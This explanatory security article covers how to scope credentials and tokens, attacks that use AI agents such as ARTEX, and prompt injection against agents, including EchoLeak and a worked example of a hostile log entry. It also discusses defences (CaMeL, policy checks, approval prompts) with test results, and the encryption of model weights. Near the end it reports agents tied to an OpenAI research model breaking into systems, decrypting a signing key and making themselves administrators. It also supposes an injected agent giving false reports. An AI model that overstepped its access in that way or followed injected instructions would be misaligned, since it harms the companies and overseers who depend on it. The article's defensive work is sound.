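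People also give credentials too broad a scope by mistake. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft AI Researchers Leaked 38TB of Secrets, Private Keys, & Passwords* describes an older case in which researchers shared data on GitHub through a storage token. The token gave access to the entire storage account, including backups of personal computers and over 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

Permission to create credentials needs particular care because an intruder can use it to turn brief access into lasting access. Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker, Storm-2949, who had taken over some employees' accounts and tried to add a new credential to an application's account, which would have kept working after the employees changed their passwords. The attempt failed because the attacker lacked the necessary permission. However, the attacker then deceived three more employees and took over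 their accounts, so the limited permissions had blocked only one route.

### What a signed token contains

Many systems issue signed tokens, often in the JSON Web Token format. A signed token is a short text with several named fields, followed by a digital signature. Suppose the token service issues one to the restart agent at 14:00.

| Field | Value in the example | What the control plane checks |
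|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's token service | It trusts this issuer |
| Subject | The restart agent | It has an account for this identity |
| Audience | The control plane | The token is meant for the control plane and not for another service |
| Scope | Restart web servers 1 to 40 | The scope covers the request |
| Expiry | 14:10 | That time has not passed |

The token service calculates the signature from the fields and its secret signing key. The control plane first verifies the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. Changing even one character in the fields makes verification fail, so if someone has changed "restart" to "delete", the control plane rejects the request. If the signature is valid, the control plane checks each field.

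A valid signature shows only that the issuer created the token. If the control plane skipped the audience check, an intruder in the log service could copy a token the agent had sent there and present it to the control plane as if the agent had sent it. The signature would be valid, and the request would succeed if the token's scope covered it.

Anyone who obtains the signing key, as the intruders at Hugging Face did, can write a token with any subject, scope and expiry date, and every server that trusts the issuer will accept it. To stop the forgeries, the company has to replace the key and make every server stop trusting the old one, which also invalidates all the genuine tokens signed with it. In systems that use the same secret to create and verify signatures, an intruder on any server that verifies tokens can also forge them.

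### Tying a token to one machine

An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. A company can limit the damage from theft by binding the token to a key that belongs to the program or machine using it (the client). The restart agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The token service writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the agent uses its private key to sign a few details, such as the time and the action. The control plane checks that the signature was made with the key pair identified by the fingerprint.

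A thief who copies a bound token from a log file can't use it, because the private key was never in the log. Binding gives less protection if the thief can also read the agent's files, since the private key may be among them. A security chip that uses the private key without releasing it prevents the key from being copied, but someone who controls the machine can still use the chip to sign requests.

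### Why signed tokens are hard to cancel

A company can instead use tokens that are long random strings with no information in them. Each time a server receives one, it looks up what the token permits in a central service. To revoke a token, the company deletes its entry, and the next request that uses it fails. But every request has to wait for the central service, and all requests fail when that service is down.

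A signed token is self-contained, so a server can check it without contacting the token service. This is faster and still works during an outage, but the check won't detect a revoked token. The company could publish a list of revoked tokens. Servers would need to keep fetching the latest version, and a server that missed an update would still accept a stolen token listed in it.

Many companies combine the two methods. The agent gets a signed token that lasts ten minutes and a longer-lived renewal token that works only at the central service. If the company revokes the renewal token, the agent can't get another signed token, and the last one expires within ten minutes. Servers that can do serious damage, such as those that can delete a database, can still check every request with the central service.

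If all of a company's tokens leak at once, it may prefer to stop the service. *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an AI-driven attack exposed the live tokens, names and scrambled passwords of all Chainalysis users. The company shut down some services in response.

### How much a short life helps

Suppose a token is valid for *L* minutes and leaks at a random moment in that period, and the thief needs *t* minutes to use it. The theft succeeds if at least *t* minutes remain, which has probability 1 − *t*/*L* if *L* is longer than *t*, and zero otherwise.

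| Life of the token | Thief needs 5 minutes | Thief needs 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 98% |
| 1 year | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Cutting a token's life from a year to an hour greatly reduces how long a thief keeps access, though it makes little difference if the thief acts within five minutes. On average a stolen token has half its life left, so the thief gets about half an hour instead of six months. The shorter life also protects against slow thefts, since an hour-long token found in an old file a week later no longer works, while a year-long one probably does.

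The second column matters because AI agents are reducing the time a thief needs. If a thief needs one minute rather than five, the ten-minute token fails to stop nine thefts in ten, up from five in ten. The calculation may also understate the risk, because programs often request a token just before they use it, so a thief who copies it from a request gets one with most of its life left.

### When the intruder controls the machine

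Short-lived tokens don't keep out an intruder who controls the machine that receives each new one. If someone takes over the restart agent's machine for three days and the agent gets a new token every ten minutes, the intruder can read all 432. Workload identity doesn't help either, because the platform issues tokens to whatever is running on that machine under the agent's account.

Microsoft (2026) found an attack of this kind in May. Someone had published malicious packages in npm, a public library of code, under names that resembled real packages. When a developer or an automated process installed one, the package collected credentials from the machine, including the temporary ones that Amazon's cloud issues to machines and programs. A company that had replaced every stored key with workload identity could still have lost those temporary credentials.

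Short-lived tokens help once the company has removed the intruder. If the company shuts down the agent's machine, any copied tokens expire within ten minutes, whereas a copied static key works until someone cancels it. During the three days before the intruder is removed, only the token's scope limits the damage.

### How attackers use ARTEX to find leaked secrets

In the second half of 2026, attackers began to automate the search for leaked secrets with ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The operator sets a goal in plain language, one AI agent plans the steps, and others carry them out and record what they find. According to Help Net Security, the user Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July and attackers were using it within weeks. The author closed the project after the security company CrowdStrike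 reported an ARTEX attack on a South Korean finance company on 7 October. By then users had made more than 12,000 copies.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes how attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets. Anyone who holds such a secret can sign in as a company's application. An application can't answer a prompt on a phone as a person can, so its secret is often the only proof of identity it gives. The attackers' agents then used the applications' permissions inside the companies.

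In one case, an agent was taking data from a company's Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and keys, five minutes after it started searching GitHub. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, adds that the agent's first requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface. The agent corrected the mistake in about 28 seconds. Infobae notes that this was a single case, not an average. It is also unclear whether the tool was ARTEX, since Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributes the case to AI agents in general and does not name ARTEX. Whichever tool it was, the agent needed a leaked application secret that still worked.

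GitGuardian tested how well ARTEX finds such secrets by hiding nine credentials in a simulated repository. The researchers gave the agent no special tool for finding them. It found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated, including a key that a developer had deleted in the next version of the file. It began looking within 13 seconds, even when the researchers asked only for a general security review. The model refused to use the credentials it found, so the test measured only its ability to find them.

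Attackers also use ARTEX to guess passwords. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Storm-0940, a group Microsoft links to the Chinese state, had more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in one attack, making up to 2,900 attempts a minute. The group still went from choosing targets to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names five other groups that use the program.

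According to CrowdStrike figures reported by Help Net Security, a group with links to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders went on to act inside nine of them, which suggests that most targets are not compromised. A person directed the agents at important moments. Google's researchers call the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective. In one of Google's cases, attackers went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes.

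An attacker may need only one forgotten key. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an ARTEX attack on Barracuda that began with a cloud key nobody was using. The attacker compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone noticed. Deleting an unused key takes almost no effort and interrupts nobody's work, so it is a sensible place for a company to start.

### Chainstack's default password

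Chainstack, which runs computers for blockchain companies, lost customer data in October 2026 through a series of badly issued credentials. The company says it has high confidence that the intruder used ARTEX. According to The Block, the intruder got in through a Grafana monitoring page that staff had set up for testing. The page was open to the internet and still had its default administrator password.

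A server behind that page offered software tools to AI models. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports that the server required no login, although its account had administrator rights over the whole development cluster. 24-ore's *Chainstack zbulon sulm kibernetik me agjentë të inteligjencës artificiale* relays further details from the company's report. The table lists each step of the breach with a control that could have stopped it.

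| Date | What the intruder used | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Default password on a public monitoring page | A unique password, and access only through a VPN |
| After entry | Tool server with no login and administrator rights | A login, and rights to the tools' own tasks only |
| 29 October | Machine credentials that reached production | Separate credentials for development and production |
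| 31 October | Permission to read stored secrets in bulk | Permission for each program to read only its own secrets |
| 31 October | A VPN key that led to the database network | A short-lived key bound to one approved device |

Chainstack detected the intruder and cut off access on 31 October. By then the intruder had reached customers' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. The company found no evidence that the intruder had used a software flaw, so installing every available update would not have prevented the breach. Changing the default password might have prevented it, but the tool server would have remained open to anyone who got into the development network by another route.

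### Keys that a supplier holds

A company can manage its own credentials well and still lose a copy it gave to a supplier. OpenCode, which makes an AI agent for programmers, runs a service called Console that lets a team share access to AI models. The customer stores its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in Console, which uses them on the team's behalf. Team members never see the keys, so they can't leak them or take them to another job. But Console holds many customers' keys in one place.

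On 16 October 2026 someone gained access to those stored keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the intruder got in through an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The breach affected 1.4 per cent of Console's users, and OpenCode linked it to a large distillation attack, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. OpenCode could have deleted customers' keys from the old system before the shutdown was complete. Customers could have limited their losses by giving Console a separate key with a spending limit. They could then have cancelled that key without interrupting anything else.

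State-backed groups steal suppliers' keys as well. Microsoft (2025) found that Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, had been using stolen keys since late 2024 to get into the systems of suppliers' customers. The keys came from cloud software companies, data management companies, and companies that manage other organisations' administrator accounts. A customer can reduce this risk by giving each supplier its own narrowly scoped credential and cancelling it when the contract ends.

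### What thieves do with AI-service keys

A key for an AI service lets its holder use a model and charge the cost to the key's owner. Security companies call the theft and misuse of such access LLMjacking. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) links the theft of AI access tokens to a series of breaches that companies disclosed in the autumn.

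Some thieves sell the credentials they steal. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) relays Google's account of TeamPCP, a criminal group that plants malicious code in software packages to collect credentials. The group sells the data it collects or works with gangs that extort money from the victims. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, the same group, which CrowdStrike calls Altered Spider, compromised more than 300 packages in one day. Brokers also sell ready-made access to companies. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* found that they had advertised access to 277 technology organisations.

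Other thieves use the keys themselves. Black Engineer reports that Amazon set up decoy AI services and recorded the requests that attackers' agents sent to them between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest ARTEX campaign that Amazon saw, agents ran on stolen AI keys while they searched for more, so the victims paid for the search and each new key let it continue. Sysdig describes an intruder who found credentials in public cloud storage, then used the victim's account to run AI models and rent processors to train a model.

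A credential's owner can lose a lot of money to unauthorised use before anyone sees a bill. CrowdStrike recorded one campaign that made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At one cent a request, that would have cost the owner almost $2,000. A limit of 100 requests a minute would have let through only 200 of them. A company whose own traffic rises sharply can't set the limit that low without sometimes cutting off its own users, but it can give each application a separate key with a limit that suits it.

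## Deciding what an AI agent may do

An attacker can get the restart agent to carry out a request without stealing its short-lived token, because outsiders can write some of the text the agent reads before it acts. Before a company gives an agent permissions, it therefore has to consider who can influence the agent as well as who could steal its credentials.

An outsider's influence over an agent depends partly on how much the user leaves the agent to decide. *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of prompt injection, sorted simulated banking tasks by how precisely the user had described them. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defences, attacks succeeded in 13.9 per cent of cases when the user had specified the task fully, but 66.7 per cent when the user had left the choice of action open. The groups were small, so the figures are rough. "Restart server 12" is a fully specified task, while "Find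 out what is wrong with server 12 and fix it" leaves the action open. The ability to handle open requests like this makes an agent more useful than a script.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The worker program at Hugging Face that returned its own files to a stranger was a confused deputy, although it contained no AI model.

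The usual remedy is for the program to check what the requester may do before using its own permissions. If the worker had checked whether the person who uploaded the dataset could read those files, it would have refused.

Prompt injection makes this check much harder. The model receives the company's instructions, the engineer's request and the server's log as one text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that language models treat everything in that text as potential instructions, and that ordinary language can't be screened as strictly as database inputs. Nothing in a log entry proves who wrote it either, so the agent doesn't know whose permissions to check.

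### One hostile log entry, three sets of permissions

Suppose server 12 stops responding and a support engineer asks the agent to get it working again. The engineer is allowed to restart any of the forty servers, read their disks and look up customers' records. A separate program fetches the log and passes it to the agent. One entry contains text that an outsider typed into the contact form on the company's website. The text includes instructions for any AI system that reads it to send out the customer records and then delete the servers. Assume that the model follows those instructions.

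| The agent's permissions | What the outsider gets | What the control plane refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | All customer records and the deletion of all forty servers | Nothing |
| The same as the engineer's | The records that the engineer can look up, and restarts of any server | Deleting servers or creating accounts |
| A token to restart server 12 once | One restart, which the engineer wanted anyway | Everything else |

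Giving the agent the engineer's permissions prevents the worst damage but still exposes the customer records, which the agent doesn't need for a restart. The engineer needs access to them for other work.

The one-action token works only if the model can't influence what the token permits. If the agent could request any token after reading the log, the hostile text in the log could influence that request too. The token service should set the token's permissions based on the engineer's request, before the agent opens the log, or follow fixed rules that the agent can't change.

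Even with the narrowest token, the agent may give the engineer a false report. The agent might blame the fault on a security program and advise the engineer to switch it off, which the engineer may have permission to do. Narrow tokens are also less convenient. If server 12 failed because its disk was full, a restart won't help, and the agent must get a different token before it can delete old files.

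### How repetition helps the attacker

An attacker can fill in a contact form many times with little effort. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent in 10 attempts, 63 per cent in 100 and 99 per cent in 500.

An injection that fails once may fail every time, while an attacker who rewrites it after each failure may succeed more often than calculated. But the calculation shows why a defence that stops 99 per cent of injections can be inadequate for an agent that reads text from the public all day. Repeated attacks don't weaken a limit on permissions. If a token allows only one restart, an attacker who succeeds a hundred times still gets only one.

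### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, showed that an agent with only its user's permissions can still leak data. Copilot has access by design to a user's emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Researchers at Aim Security, who named the flaw EchoLeak, found that one email from outside could make Copilot send confidential information to the attacker the next time the user asked it a related question. The user didn't have to click on anything.

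The user was allowed to read the files, and Copilot was allowed to read them for the user, so no permission check would have failed. Reddy and Gujral attribute the problem to a breach of least privilege, because Copilot brought an outsider's email into the same text as internal documents. Keeping the two apart would have stopped the attack at that step. Stricter limits on outbound connections would have stopped it later, because the data left through a Microsoft service that Copilot's rules allowed it to contact. Microsoft had a filter to detect injected instructions, but the email got past it.

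Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical, scoring it 9.3 out of 10, but said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. The GCVE (2025) record includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also lists no exploitation.

Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing a data leak in an AI product in real use. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, sees it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, so it shows that the attack was possible in a widely used product but not how often criminals try it.

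Willison identifies three conditions that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send data out. The restart agent has to read logs, so the company can't keep attackers' text away from it, but it can deny the agent customer records and outside connections. This would protect only against theft, since an agent without private data or internet access could still delete a server if its permissions allowed that.

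### Separate identities and delegated tokens

An agent that uses an engineer's own account has all the drawbacks of a shared account, so it needs its own identity.

When the agent works on someone's behalf, it should present a delegated token, which names both the agent and the person who asked. The token should permit an action only if the user and the agent are both allowed to take it and the task needs it. In the example, the engineer may look up customers but the agent may not, so the token excludes customer lookups. Both may restart any of the forty servers, but the task concerns server 12, so the token covers only that one.

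The same rule applies when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how hostile text in a database can reach one agent and then spread to a second. If each agent can pass on only part of its own permissions, an injection can't gain permissions as it spreads.

Delegation is harder to set up for agents that work without a user. If the restart agent repairs servers overnight, no user has made a request, so only *A* and *T* remain, and someone has to define both in advance. The company also has to keep a list of every agent's permissions and update it whenever an agent's job changes.

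### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to data and software. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and another, called a client, connects to it for the agent. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year.

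The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dates from 28 July and makes authorisation optional. A tool server with no login, like the one that exposed Chainstack, can therefore comply with the protocol. The authorisation rules apply to connections over the web. A server that runs on the user's machine and communicates directly with the client should instead take credentials from its environment, so its permissions depend on what the user has stored there.

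Servers that do use authorisation must follow stricter rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) makes the audience check compulsory. A server that calls another service must get a separate token and not pass on the one it received. To prevent confused deputy attacks, an MCP server that uses one fixed identity with an outside service on behalf of many clients must get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

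MCP also has a procedure for requesting more permissions during a task. When a token's scope is too narrow, the server specifies the permissions required, and the client can request a new token. The client asks for the new permissions together with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose existing access. As a result, an agent's permissions can grow during a long task without shrinking. A company can limit this build-up by making the agent start each task with a new, narrow token.

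The July release of MCP made six changes to authorisation, which Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes as clarifications of established practice. One requires the client to check which service issued a response, if the response names its issuer. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that this matters because a single MCP client may deal with a dozen services that issue tokens, and an attacker could try to make the client attribute a response to the wrong service.

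None of the six changes gives agents a standard identity. In August the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that authorisation still assumes a person approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents acting for someone who isn't there. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, includes agent identity, narrower permissions for agents that other agents start, and finishing a method of binding tokens to a client's key. The next release has moved from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and the maintainers say that priorities may still change. Until then, companies have to design these controls themselves.

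### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has been working on the same problem since February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The candidates include MCP, OAuth (the token standard MCP builds on) and SPIFFE, which gives running programs a workload identity.

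Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Least privilege was easy to define for the restart agent because restarting was its whole job, but an agent that repairs unfamiliar faults has no fixed list of actions. They also ask how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them, and how to limit the harm after a prompt injection succeeds.

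The project would at first cover only agents inside an organisation, not those from untrusted outside sources. It would help with the restart agent but not with a stranger's shopping agent that visits the company's website.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has published a summary of them. In November 2026, its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the work as soliciting comments. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) NIST intends to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but companies can't use it yet.

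### A policy check outside the model

A company can also place a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program checks each action the agent proposes against fixed rules before the action runs. It never treats a log entry as an instruction, so hostile text in a log can't make it allow an exception. The company might start with these rules for the restart agent.

| What the agent requests | What the policy check does |
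|---|---|
| Restart a server that the monitoring system also reports as down | Allows it, up to three times an hour |
| Restart more than three servers within an hour | Holds the request until an engineer approves it |
| Delete a server or its disk | Refuses |

The first rule relies on the monitoring system because the agent's explanation may come from the attacker. With a limit of three restarts an hour, an attacker would need at least 13 hours to restart all forty servers unless an engineer approved more.

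Rules based only on the action are not enough when the same action is legitimate for one person and fraudulent for another. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a check that runs on a different machine from the agent and verifies who sent each message. The check blocked five cases of impersonation that such rules couldn't have distinguished from the owner's requests.

Strict rules also block legitimate work. In simulated banking tasks, the *aiAuthZ* check allowed payments only to approved recipients. When there was no attack, the share of tasks that the agents completed fell from 100 to 80 per cent, entirely because the check blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Someone has to keep the list of approved recipients up to date, and the check will enforce any mistake in the rules every time.

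### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tries to prevent an agent from taking orders from hostile text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. The design would work as follows for the restart agent.

1. A privileged model reads the engineer's request, but not the log, and writes a plan: read the log of server 12, identify the fault, and restart the server if a program has crashed.
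2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the log and names the fault.
3. The program carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the company's rules before it uses a tool.

The outsider's instruction to send out customer records reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. If the plan included sending an email, the program could reject an address that came from the log. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a simple network restriction. If the network allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message, because the restriction doesn't depend on where the data came from.

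Even with this separation, the outsider's text could lead the quarantined model to report a crash that never happened, and the plan would then restart a healthy server. CaMeL suits tasks that someone can plan before seeing the data, but a repair agent often can't choose the next step until it has read the log. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also notes that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, which makes it hard to analyse a plan in advance and prove that no data can leak.

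### What the defences achieve in tests

Researchers often compare these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary office tasks and places hostile instructions in the material it reads. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs across simulated workspace, banking, travel and Slack settings. The main measures are how often attacks succeed and how many of the users' tasks the agent completes.

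*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports a modest drop in completed tasks. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a newer design, which turns a company's written policy into a check outside the model. The paper compared the design with four alternatives on one part of AgentDojo, using the same model and attack.

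| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Cost in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | None |
| Marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it | 36.5% | Almost none |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 31.9% | Almost none |
| Removing tools that the task doesn't seem to need | 11.8% | More than twice that of the policy check |
| Policy check outside the model | 0% | 8.3 percentage points |

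Of the two defences that rely on the model's cooperation, one prevented about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and the other about a third. The policy check stopped them all, but lost the equivalent of four of the 48 runs without an attack. *NOMOS* presents this as a trade-off, since a company that could tolerate some successful attacks might prefer the methods that lose fewer runs.

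The policy check could still fail, even though no attack succeeded against it in testing. *NOMOS* ran 144 pairs twice, for 288 attacks. A defence with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would stop all 288 about 6 per cent of the time if the runs were independent, and nearly a quarter of the time if the repeats added no information. An attacker who made a hundred independent attempts against that defence would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A better reason to trust the policy check is that its rules are fixed and engineers can read them.

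Filters that search for hostile text have done less well against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* tested a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. It stopped every attack in a fixed set, but when the researchers generated new attacks to get around it, 8.2 per cent succeeded. The filter also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent.

Guards differ in how much they interfere with an agent's work. *CT0* (2026), which describes an AI model for cybersecurity, compared several in the same test. Without a guard, 16 of 64 attempted attacks succeeded and the agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks. With one version of the guard, 4 attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 13 ordinary tasks. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and it completed 22. A third guard, which looked for fixed patterns of text, blocked all 64 attacks, but the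 agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard. All the guards faced the same two fixed attacks, so the results may not hold for new ones.

Newer models resist the standard attacks better. In *aiAuthZ*, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried out none of the attackers' goals in 20 pairs each, even with no defence. A model that fell for one attack in ten would still resist all 20 about 12 per cent of the time, so the test was too small to show that the models are safe. Fable 5 also completed none of the users' tasks while under attack. If the restart agent behaved this way, an outsider could keep server 12 offline by adding hostile text to its log.

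### Approval prompts

A company can require a person to approve each irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a disk. Supporters point out that a prompt injection may cause the model to request a deletion, but the approver can compare the request with the job and see that nobody asked for one. SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, argues that a human should approve an agent's requests for greater permissions. Some companies also require a second employee to approve the most damaging actions.

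The argument against frequent approval prompts is that people learn to click through them. An engineer who received 200 requests a day and spent 20 seconds on each would lose over an hour. Nearly all the requests would be harmless, so the engineer would have little reason to keep reading them closely. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), submitted to NIST, acknowledges that approving every interaction creates friction. The MCP specification also warns that badly chosen scopes may require frequent user interaction. Apiiro's study of Claude Code shows that developers switch prompts off, but it does not show how often they approve a harmful action.

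The objection is strongest against prompts for routine actions, and the policy check can handle most of those actions. With the rules above, the engineer would see a request only when more than three servers failed within an hour, and would have more reason to read it. The control plane should write the prompt from the actual request, for example "Restart servers 1 to 40 now". If the agent wrote its own explanation, hostile text could lead it to describe a dangerous request as routine maintenance.

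Approval can't prevent every harm. In EchoLeak, Copilot read an email and answered a question, and no sensible company would ask its staff to approve such ordinary actions one by one.

### Agents in industrial control

At a waterworks or chemical plant, more actions are irreversible. The main official guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025 with the backing of nine agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The risks CISA names include models that become less accurate as conditions in the plant change, and AI systems that bypass safety procedures.

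SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* lists the guidance's four principles: understanding the risks of AI, considering where to use it, establishing governance, and building safety and security into the systems. Cyber Compliance Watch adds that the last principle includes human oversight and plans for responding to incidents that involve AI. The principles are broad enough that two plants could follow them and still give their agents very different permissions. The guidance also predates the break-in at Hugging Face.

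Suppose a waterworks lets an agent adjust the speed of a pump. Engineers could set a safe range in the pump's own controller, say between 40 and 60 per cent of full speed, and give the agent no permission to change that range. If hostile text in a maintenance report led the agent to request 100 per cent, the controller would reject the request. The agent could still switch between 40 and 60 per cent every few seconds and wear out the pump, so the engineers would also need to set a limit in the controller on how often the speed can change.

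## Encrypting model weights and data, and guarding the keys

Permission checks protect data only when access goes through the software that runs them. Someone who takes a disk out of a server can connect it to another machine and bypass the company's control plane. Encryption still protects the data in that case, because it uses a key, a secret string of random bytes, to make a file unreadable to anyone without the key.

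Encrypting the weights leaves the company with a small key to guard as well as a large file. RAND noted in 2024 that the weights of the most advanced models took up terabytes, and that this size made theft easier to monitor or prevent. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, and an engineer could copy it onto a sheet of paper as 64 characters. If a thief already has the encrypted weights, monitoring for large transfers is unlikely to detect the theft of the key.

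### Storage, transit and use

Data needs encryption in three places, and each stops a different attacker.

| Where the data is | Who encryption stops | Who can still read the data |
|---|---|---|
| In storage, on disks and backups | Someone who steals a disk or copies files without the key | An intruder in a program that may request decryption |
| In transit between machines | Someone who taps the cable | An intruder on the machine at either end |
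| In use, in a running machine's memory | Someone who controls the machine's operating system | Someone who exploits the protected program or attacks the hardware |

Saved model versions from an old training run may sit on a disk for months, so encrypting them in storage protects them nearly all the time. Storage encryption does much less to protect a model that customers are using. RAND assumes that companies have to keep such models constantly available online, and ordinary processors can calculate only with decrypted numbers. The weights are therefore always readable in a normal server's memory, even if its disks are well encrypted.

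The customer database has the same weakness. Encrypting its disk would not stop an intruder who found the database password on server 12, because the database decrypts records for anyone who logs in with a valid password.

### Envelope encryption for a 1 TB file

Companies usually protect large files with envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and an outer key encrypts the data key. The outer key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and does not release them.

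Suppose the company from the earlier examples has finished training a model and wants to store its weights, a file of 1 TB.

1. A program generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the terabyte with it.
2. The program sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it with the outer key and returns the result.
3. The program stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights and erases the readable data key from memory.
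4. Later, a server needs to load the model. It sends the encrypted data key to the company's key service, along with its workload identity.
5. The key service checks a policy that lists which identities may ask for decryption. If the server is on the list, the HSM decrypts the data key and the service returns it over an encrypted connection.
6. The server decrypts the weights into its memory.

The HSM handles only 32 bytes, so the company doesn't have to send a terabyte through a small device. One outer key can also protect the data keys of thousands of files.

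Replacing the outer key takes just as little computation. The HSM decrypts the data key with the old outer key and encrypts it again with the new one. The encrypted terabyte doesn't change, so a company can replace the outer key on a regular schedule without interrupting anyone.

If the data key for a one-terabyte model leaks, the company has to generate a new key and re-encrypt the whole terabyte, which takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. If 50 saved versions of that size shared the key, re-encrypting them all would take about 14 hours. When each version has its own data key, a leaked key exposes only one version, and only that version has to be re-encrypted.

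Re-encryption doesn't protect copies that a thief has already taken, because anyone with the old encrypted file and the old data key can still read the weights. The company also has to find and delete any old copies it has forgotten, including backups, because the old key still opens them. OpenAI took similar steps to contain the internal research model behind most of the July attack. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying them.

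Replacing only the outer key after a break-in may not be enough. An intruder who could use the outer key and had copied the encrypted data key may already have decrypted the data key, so the company has to treat that key as leaked too.

A company can also permanently lose access to its own weights if its only HSM fails, so it should keep the outer key in at least two devices in different buildings. Destroying a key on purpose is a useful way to delete data. If each customer's records are encrypted with their own data key, the company can destroy that key to make every copy of the records unreadable, including those in backups the company can't locate.

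### Who can ask for decryption

The HSM will decrypt any data key that the policy allows, so an overly permissive policy can defeat the encryption. For the new model, the policy might allow requests from the serving program in the serving cluster and refuse all others, including those from the restart agent and the engineers who maintain the disks. An administrator who can edit the policy can add an account to it, so the company should give permission to edit it only to people who have no access to the encrypted files.

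The security of the key service also depends on the credentials it accepts. OpenAI says that on 19 July agents broke further into its research environment and gained access to tokens for its cloud secrets manager. Such a token might let its holder request secrets without attacking the encryption.

Some companies defeat their own encryption by keeping the key next to the encrypted file. OpenAI reports a similar case, in which agents found an encrypted signing key and the means to decrypt it in a part of a package store that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left both there. The later agents decrypted the key and used it to make themselves administrators of the store.

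### When the intruder acts as an authorised program

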